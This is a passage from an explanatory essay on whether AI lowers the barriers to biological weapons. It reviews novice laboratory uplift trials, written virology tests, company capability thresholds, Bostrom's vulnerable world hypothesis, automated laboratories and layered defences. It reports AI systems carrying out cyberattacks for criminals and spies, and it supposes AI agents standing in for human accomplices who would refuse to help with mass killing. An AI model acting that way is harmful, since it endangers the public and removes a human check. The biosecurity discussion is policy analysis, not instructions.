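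Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has broader backing than most proposals in AI policy. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting it, as did Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter, which the think tank helped to organise. Inglesby, who had criticised the horsepox work eight years earlier, and his colleague Moritz Hanke also called for mandatory screening in a commentary that *Science* published alongside the phage study.

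The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to affect screening abroad even without a treaty, because foreign companies that want to sell to American customers would have a reason to screen.

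## What trials show about AI and the skill barrier

The fourth step of the argument is that AI mainly supplies information and design. If so, a beginner with a chatbot should know more than a beginner with a search engine but be little better at practical work. Early experiments could not test this because they only involved writing. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, teams planned imaginary biological attacks with or without the chatbots of 2023, and the judges found no significant difference between the plans. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since put beginners in real laboratories and given others much harder written tests, with very different results.

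### The Active Site trial

The largest physical trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks. Three of these, the "core" tasks, represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

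Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using chatbots. They then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone and without a teacher. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve but not how. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. Active Site had registered its main measure in advance, so it could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

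That measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The rates for the individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers.

| Success rate | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Easiest of the five tasks | 82% | 78% |
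| Second easiest | 69% | 55% |
| Third | 16% | 18% |
| Fourth | 18% | 12% |
| Hardest | 10% | 7% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest, 69% against 55%, was close to significant (*P* = 0.059), and AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues made four comparisons of this kind. If the four were independent, the probability of getting at least one *P* value that low by chance would be about 10%.

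Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher among AI users for 21 of them. The steps depend on one another, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead, which makes this result weaker evidence than the count suggests. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6, and gave a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result. AI probably helped people a little with the intermediate steps, but it didn't noticeably increase the number who finished.

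### How much help the trial could have missed

For the three core tasks together, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. According to the trial's calculations, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an improvement if AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had raised it to about 17%.

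Active Site had planned for many more successes than the trial produced. In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but four did. A standard calculation from the published counts puts AI's effect between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7, which excludes the 15-point gain they expected. But they also expected AI to roughly double the success rate (27 ÷ 12 = 2.25), and a doubling is still within the confidence interval. The trial therefore showed that they had overestimated beginners, with or without AI, but not that they had overestimated how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

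The trial's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers simplified some of the tasks and let people do them separately, which made the trial easier than any real project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

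The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half were studying biological subjects, though few had done much practical work. People who had never studied biology might have needed AI more, or might have been less able to use it.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial with a more favourable result for AI. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

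On the first attempt, three of the five people using AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and two. The paper gives the total without AI as three, but the attempts it describes add up to two. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. An expert helped people who got stuck, so the final totals partly reflect the expert's help.

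Romero-Severson and colleagues say their trial was too small for statistical conclusions. It is mainly useful as a guide to designing such tests. If most people can do a task without AI, AI has little room to improve their results, and the researchers thought their procedure had this problem. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, since hardly anybody in either group completed its core tasks. A good test needs a level of difficulty between these two, and finding it takes many trial runs.

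They also noticed that the chatbot's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. Extra detail doesn't always help, particularly when the reader can't tell which parts matter.

### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Its developers wanted questions that require experience and can't be answered just by looking things up. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty.

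*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) tested what happened when beginners used such models. Fifty-seven novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, who had no scientific background, took the written tests, some with AI and some without. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks.

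Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI, a little more than threefold. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four for which expert scores were available.

The table combines their results on the virology test with two later scores from *Section 2*, a set of online notes on an Anthropic safety report.

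| Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone (April 2026) | 57% |

Each question lists several statements and gives credit only for identifying every correct one, so the experts' score of 22% is less poor than it looks. The experts also worked under unusual conditions, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no chance to consult colleagues. The test therefore shows that AI can outscore a specialist working alone under time pressure, but not that a novice with AI could do the specialist's job.

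AI made a significant difference on all but one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI gave no advantage there because they had given all the participants a paper containing much of what they needed. If they are right, AI had mostly been helping people find information in the other tasks, as the sceptics say. But some participants had accidentally received incomplete instructions for this part, so it is not a clean comparison.

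### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The writer of a test question has already done part of the work by stating the problem in technical language and including the relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything has gone wrong, let alone know how to describe it. Real results are also often unclear. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, criticises tests that use images chosen for scientific papers, and introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data instead.

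Written tests also mark each answer separately, so someone who gets 80% of the questions right scores well. A laboratory project fails if any essential part of it fails, so the 20% that person got wrong may be enough to prevent any result.

Another difference is in how people used the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, chatbots working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. In the Active Site trial, 40% of AI users never showed a chatbot a picture of their work. Better training might have helped, but using AI more probably wouldn't have helped, because the heaviest users were no more successful than the rest on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

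Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These results support the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, but some details of the trial don't fit it well. AI users had the clearest advantage on a task that specialists had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half the people without AI also completed that task, so the specialists had probably overestimated how much unwritten skill it needed. Where AI failed to help, the problem was sometimes the information itself.

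### Wrong advice as a cause of failure

Some people took the Active Site result as evidence that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Most participants would fail under either explanation, so the completion rates cannot show which is right. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to distinguish between the two by reviewing the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks.

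*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on one task that required both planning and practical work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to start preparing for it, and 12 completed it. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had ended up using a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had a correct plan, which made nearly all the failures look practical.

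This raises the estimated success rate for the practical part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished, or roughly a third of the AI group. AI would then have shown a substantial benefit, since 18% of the internet group completed the same task.

That estimate is optimistic, since the people who had a good plan may also have been better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as the highest possible success rate, and acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed anyway. Even at 41%, most people with a good plan failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle.

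Bad advice from chatbots can't be the main reason beginners found this task hard, because people without AI did about as well. It better explains why having a chatbot made so little difference.

The most important finding for the larger argument is that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. The newer models also handled poorly worded questions better. Knowing what to ask is part of an expert's skill, and beginners need less of it if a model can interpret their questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift. But they tested the models' advice, not people following it, so this is still a prediction about what would happen in a laboratory.

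Newer models also still have trouble with scientific judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked AI systems what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five systems, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, but they didn't recognise what was important without being told.

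This is close to the sceptics' distinction between having information and knowing what to do with it, but here it applies to the AI system rather than the user. However, the criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, and another choice might have been equally good. The 41% score would be much easier to interpret if human scientists had been scored on the same decisions.

### Can beginners learn, and can they judge the advice?

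A week before the reanalysis, SecureBio published an argument against treating inexperience as protection. In it, Jia and colleagues argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too much, and they support this by sorting laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

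They also point out that many people learn the basics. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in biological engineering. Many of the necessary lessons are freely available, and many procedures still work despite some mistakes.

The Active Site trial supports part of this. Some beginners learned real laboratory skills within eight weeks, using nothing but the internet. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed each of the other two core tasks. Students at universities and in competitions also have teachers, classmates and working equipment, so their success says more about how well people learn with support than about how well they learn alone. (Nelly Mak helped write both the essay and the reanalysis, so the two aren't independent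 judgements.)

The evidence mostly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's separate objection that beginners can't tell good advice from bad. Many people in the Active Site trial took flawed plans into the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that when novices were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

About 83% of the AI users in that study tried to verify what a model told them, but checking did not solve the problem. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to get better results. On those tests, beginners who used their own judgement were more likely to spoil a good answer than to catch a bad one.

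The sceptics' objection therefore depends on how often the models are wrong. If a chatbot makes serious mistakes in a quarter of its answers, a user who can't spot them will soon go wrong. If the rate is 1%, that user will do much better but may still fail at a long project, because 100 independent pieces of advice have a 63% chance of including at least one serious mistake. The user may be able to recover by noticing that something has failed and trying again, and newer models may be better at helping with that too.

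### Who gains most

Many specialists expect AI to help people with some training more than it helps complete beginners. Trained people can ask precise questions, reject implausible answers and act on good ones. But they also have less to learn, so it isn't obvious that they will gain more.

Most of the evidence comes from written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher with AI and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two trials of how much AI helps people. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable.

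Whether experts "gain more" also depends on how the gain is measured. The biologists' score rose by 27 percentage points, or 1.7 times. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices gained only 12 points, but their accuracy more than tripled. The tests were different, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but beginners could improve more in relative terms while experts get closer to finishing a difficult task.

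The security risk AI adds depends on how many people can complete a dangerous project only with its help. Beginners need much more help than people who are already close to succeeding, but there are far more beginners, so even a small increase in their chance of success could matter. The Active Site trial tested for such an increase but was too small to detect anything except a large one.

No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained people with the physical work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can improve on an established method rather than only repeat what people have written down. It doesn't show how much faster a group of scientists would complete a whole project with AI.

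In February 2026, a METR author called for work on trials with experts to begin immediately, but warned that they would be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision. As a result, there is less direct evidence about experts than about any other group, although they are the group many specialists worry about most.

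### What AI companies report

AI companies publish "system cards", reports on the abilities and risks of a new model. Until recently, few system cards included experiments with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing plans.

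The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies nevertheless added safeguards to their models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI did so in July with ChatGPT agent, which it classified as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such help. In August, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

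Anthropic's recent reports are more definite. The company uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It meets CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 placed the model above the first threshold and below the second, but called the second placement "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then updated the definition of the second threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same classification "with some uncertainty", though the two system cards may not have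 used quite the same standard.

The classification did not change with Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to develop a scientific proposal with the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. Their equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet none of the proposals scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

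If those estimates are right, AI cut about 120 hours of work to 16, but the resulting proposal probably would not work. Saving research time helps a capable team, which can discard bad ideas and try again, much more than it helps somebody who cannot recognise a bad idea.

Outsiders have questioned how Anthropic reaches these judgements. Mowshowitz agrees with the classification of Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it. MCNAIR objects in a review that much of the Mythos 5.1 decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. With so few experts, choosing one or two different people could change the outcome.

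Differences in models, users and standards of proof may explain the apparent conflict between Anthropic's first threshold and the Active Site trial, in which AI made no clear difference. Anthropic was assessing models a year newer, and someone with a basic technical background may be more capable than Active Site's beginners. A trial tests whether the data demonstrate an effect, while a company deciding on safeguards may act because it can't rule one out. Both approaches can be reasonable, but neither a precaution nor a null result proves whether AI is dangerous.

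The classifications describe the models without their safeguards, but most people cannot use them that way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version has strong restrictions on biology, and organisations must apply for access to the less restricted version.

### What a null result from 2025 can support now

The Active Site trial remains the best evidence about beginners in a laboratory, and no newer physical trial of comparable size appears to have come out by early December 2026. It supports the claim that mid-2025 chatbots did not make a difficult project easy. About 95% of the participants who used them failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

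The trial also gives a lasting reason not to infer practical ability from exam results. The AI group had access to a model that outscored 94% of virologists on a written test, but this made no clear difference to how many people finished. The higher scores of 2026 show that the models know more, but not how much of that knowledge a beginner can put into practice.

The internet group's result should stay useful for longer than the AI group's, because textbooks and videos have changed much less than chatbots since 2025. Its success rate of about 7% is a reasonable baseline for judging newer models, provided that the tasks and participants are similar. The five people who succeeded had almost no laboratory experience and completed all three core tasks without a teacher or a chatbot, so this kind of skill probably doesn't have to be taught in person.

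Wrong information was part of what held people back in the trial, and the confidence interval includes a doubling of the success rate. The trial therefore does not support the claim that AI supplies information but not skill. Nor does it show that current models give beginners no practical help. Drawing that conclusion from the 2025 result requires assuming that better advice makes no difference, which the reanalysis gives some reason to doubt. But no trial has shown that AI now gives beginners a large practical advantage either.

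A new trial could narrow the disagreement fairly cheaply. METR's author estimates that the first cost $1.9 million and suggests running one every six months. Most of the money goes to recruitment and preparation, so adding another model to a trial costs little. Finding people who can run a trial is harder than paying for it. The first took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time.

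## Whether the past pattern will hold with advanced AI

Trials can only measure existing AI systems, while much of the disagreement is about future ones. The history of weapons programmes is limited in a similar way, because almost all of it comes from a world in which people designed the weapons, many others built them, and experts took years to train. Advanced AI could change all three conditions, so forecasting from that history requires assuming either that they will last or that the weapons would stay difficult to build without them.

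### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

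Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that glass, metal and a battery had been enough instead. In that case, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would soon have made it too, and he could not have told them why they should stop without revealing it. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from its cities. The tiny minority of people who wanted to destroy a city would have been able to do it.

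Nuclear weapons are hard to build because of physical facts that nobody chose, which gives little reason to expect the next dangerous technology to be hard to build as well. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

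He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. A weapon that kills thousands is catastrophic but falls far short of this. One can therefore reject the hypothesis and still expect AI to make catastrophic weapons easier to build.

Bostrom also explains that the word "easy" causes trouble in this debate because how easy is too easy depends on how much harm one success can do. He thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort could produce a weapon able to kill billions of people.

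He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. He says he assumed a friendly world for most of his life, and thinks many people who work on advanced technology still assume it without giving an argument.

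The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence for a friendly world. If one major invention in 1,000 were a black ball, a civilisation would still have about a 74% chance of making 300 without finding one. Nielsen also points out that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire brigades, building rules and materials that don't burn easily, so an invention that could ruin one society might be manageable in another.

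### Searching for simplicity

Weapons have become more expensive because designers were looking for performance, so the rising cost is weak evidence about what someone would find by looking for the simplest weapon that works. Nielsen disagrees with the argument that if an easy means of mass destruction existed, someone would have stumbled on it by now. Matter can be arranged in so many ways that chance has tried only a minute fraction of them, even over billions of years. People who understand a system can limit their search to the arrangements they have reason to think will work, and he thinks most dangerous new weapons have come from directed searches of this kind. Advanced AI could make such searches much easier.

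It may also matter little who does the searching, because other people can copy the result. As AI gets cheaper, so should weapons whose main cost is expertise, but not weapons that need a rare material. AI abilities also spread quickly between developers. Adler (2025) notes in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed its own. If dangerous abilities spread as fast, safeguards at the leading companies would delay access to them by months rather than decades.

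However, Iraq, Libya, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo would probably have settled for a crude nuclear or biological weapon rather than a high-performance one, and none of them found an easy way to make one. Their failure is evidence that even crude weapons of these kinds are hard to build. But these programmes mostly tried to copy existing weapons, so they explored very few alternatives.

Sceptics reply that better search does not remove physical limits. The blogger eurydicelives argues in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* that many bottlenecks in biology are equipment, materials and time, and doubts that AI will make cells divide any faster. Designs also have to be tested. The post quotes Claus Wilke, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, who has tried many promising computational methods for biology and usually found the results disappointing.

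The need for testing gives less protection as predictions improve. Suppose a builder can test one design a month. If one design in 100 works, finding a working one takes more than eight years on average. If better predictions raise the success rate to one in five, the average falls to five months. The builder still has to run experiments, but they are no longer much of a barrier. Nobody knows whether AI could improve predictions that much for anything dangerous. Nielsen expects that most possible technologies will never be discovered, however much intelligence people apply, because there are too many possibilities to search.

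States can afford long test programmes, and some can hide them. For a lone actor, every failed test uses up time and money and may attract attention. A simpler weapon would therefore help lone actors most if somebody with more resources had already found and tested it, and the details had leaked.

### AI in place of other people

Kelly's theorem is that one person's power to kill has not grown. It depends on large-scale killing requiring many people's help, and on some of those people refusing. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might replace them. Amodei raises this possibility about governments. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but AI systems might not.

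Computer crime provides the best evidence so far that AI can replace an organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they are evidence of what AI can do for an attacker rather than of what it usually does.

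Computer attacks happen almost entirely inside computers, which makes them a poor guide to physical weapons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of each attack. They think AI will probably increase the rate of attempts and the chance of success, because it gives people adaptable advice while letting them work alone. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, since the physical barriers remain. They are least confident that AI will coordinate whole groups, which has no precedent. They judge only the direction of each change, not its size, and they assume that violent groups will get access to capable AI.

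Replacing people with software would make a plot easier to hide, because fewer people could give it away. But a commercial AI system runs on a company's computers, so the company can monitor requests, refuse them and report the attacker. This protection disappears if the attacker can run an equally capable model privately.

The software would still need materials and somewhere to work. According to eurydicelives, an AI-run laboratory would need either people who follow the AI's instructions or robots in a plant, and either could expose a secret project. The post describes the chance of success as the product of many probabilities, each below one. For example, if ten steps each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 35%.

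That calculation assumes one try at each step. With two independent tries at each, the chance of completing all ten rises to 90%. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether a failure ends the project, for instance because the police notice or the money runs out. AI could help people recover from technical failures, but it would be less useful after an arrest.

A reader of the post suggested a different danger, in which biological research becomes so automated that the people involved no longer understand what they are doing. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't understand their work either, but the project needed managers who did. If AI took over the managers' work as well, fewer people would be able to object or raise the alarm.

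### Automated laboratories

AutoDNA, described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, is the clearest example so far of a laboratory that AI can run. Built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, it turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Experts usually had to configure earlier automated laboratories and specify the procedure in advance, according to a Chinese science news report (Jiang [江], 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). AutoDNA's agents plan the experiment, operate the instruments, analyse the results and revise the plan. In one demonstration, the system stored data in DNA and recovered it correctly after 11,382 hardware operations.

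People still did much of the work. Stephen Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, interpreted some results and stepped in after several equipment failures. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, without living cells or animals. They did not test whether a novice could use the system to do anything dangerous, or how much it would help a novice.

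Bajema and Zarka said they would change their minds about AI and weapons if robots could do the manual work. AutoDNA does some of that work for one kind of experiment. Other laboratories are also moving toward automation. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), a public radio report, describes a laboratory at the American company Ginkgo Bioworks that aims to hand over researchers' most laborious tasks. Elsewhere, robots work around the clock, but graduate students still have to fix them (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

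Customers can already rent automated equipment from cloud laboratories. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that these laboratories have cut some experiments from months to hours. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds that they are best suited to procedures made up of standard operations, and less suited to work that needs improvisation, custom-built apparatus or hands-on expertise. Automation is therefore removing the need for practical skill in routine work first.

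The effect on security depends on who controls the machines. A customer who can't do an experiment by hand has to ask the laboratory to do it, so the laboratory can check the customer and the request. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that somebody could design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and that current biosecurity policy does not address the risks this creates. It reports proposals to check customers and to form a security consortium like the one DNA suppliers have formed.

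*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that a separate AI system should screen orders before a cloud laboratory fills them. It acknowledges that customers might evade this screening by sending the same work to unregulated machines elsewhere.

AutoDNA simulates its instructions before running them, but this catches mistakes rather than misuse. Turner quotes James Zou's commentary in *Nature*: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, accepts that the laboratory would need further safeguards, including human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

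Bostrom recommended in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a machine. The same reasoning applies to automated laboratories. While they remain large, expensive and few, they may be easier to police than skilled people. If they become cheap enough to keep at home, people will be able to use them without a company checking their orders.

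### Ability without the usual motives

Amodei suspects that, among individuals, the ability to kill on a large scale and the wish to do it are negatively correlated, because people with the ability usually have a lot to lose. He fears that AI could guide an average person through a long and difficult process, much as technical support helps people fix their computers. This wouldn't require AI to invent anything, but it could give that person the ability without the training and stable life that used to come with it.

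Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 100 want to commit mass murder and 10,000 have the ability. If motive and ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If people with the motive were only a tenth as likely as others to have the ability, it would be 0.001. Now suppose AI gives the ability to one adult in every 100, regardless of motive. The expected number rises from 0.001 to one, a thousandfold increase. A factor of 100 comes from the larger number of able people, and a factor of ten from the ability no longer being rarer among people with the motive.

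Nobody has measured this correlation, and it has exceptions, such as Kaczynski, a trained mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Still, the rarity of the motive is a serious counterargument. Amodei lists several reasons why even violent people may not want to use biological weapons: they might infect themselves, they can't easily choose their victims, and such an attack doesn't fit the military fantasies many of them have. An attacker must also stay motivated for months, and AI advice doesn't supply patience. But AI agents that did most of the work would reduce the patience needed, so this protection may weaken as the agents improve.

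Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years. He also points out that ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, can be very patient.

Organised groups face different limits. Aum had plenty of motive and kept going for five years, but secrecy, flattery and police visits all held it back. Loners are less worrying because few people intend such harm, and groups are less worrying because secret organisations are hard to run. But neither reason gives much reassurance about three or four patient people who trust one another and have an AI system that makes up for the skills they lack.

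Bostrom doubts that making the motive rarer would prevent the worst outcomes. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from an easy means of destruction by only 5% to 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation, and he treats each power of ten (one, ten, 100 and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. The risk therefore falls by about 10% if the plausible range covers three powers of ten, and by 5% if it covers six. This estimate applies only to the devastation of civilisation. For smaller attacks, each by a different person, halving the number of willing people would roughly halve the number of attacks.

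### AI-assisted defence

Defenders will have advanced AI too. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects AI to speed up drug discovery and the design of mRNA, the molecule used in some Covid-19 vaccines. It considers the security risk equally serious, because the same tools can reduce the expertise and time needed to make a biological weapon.

Amodei wants earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and faster vaccines. He expects only limited help from them for now, because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while somebody has to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) similarly calls biological risks "offense-dominant", and argues that dangerous abilities in biology are harder to observe and measure than those in computer hacking.

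The physical limits that sceptics cite also apply to defenders. If AI can't make laboratory work much faster for an attacker, it can't make vaccine trials and factories much faster either. Defences in place before an attack avoid this problem, and they can end an outbreak without preventing every infection. Bostrom therefore favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive first.

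Safeguards on AI models are another layer of defence. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Competitors could save that money by leaving classifiers out, and the Belfer Center notes that such safeguards are mostly voluntary.

Götting, the SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that he believes in the "Swiss cheese model", which combines several imperfect defences. Three independent layers that each stop half of all attempts would together stop 87.5%. They would stop fewer if people who got past one layer tended to get past the others too.

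Bostrom considers a far more drastic defence, in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously and AI looks for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He presents it as something that might be necessary in a vulnerable world, and says almost nothing about its dangers. Nielsen finds it Orwellian, but asks whether people could design surveillance that stops catastrophes and demonstrably protects liberty, which nobody has done.

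### States, groups and lone actors

Advanced AI would remove different obstacles for different actors.
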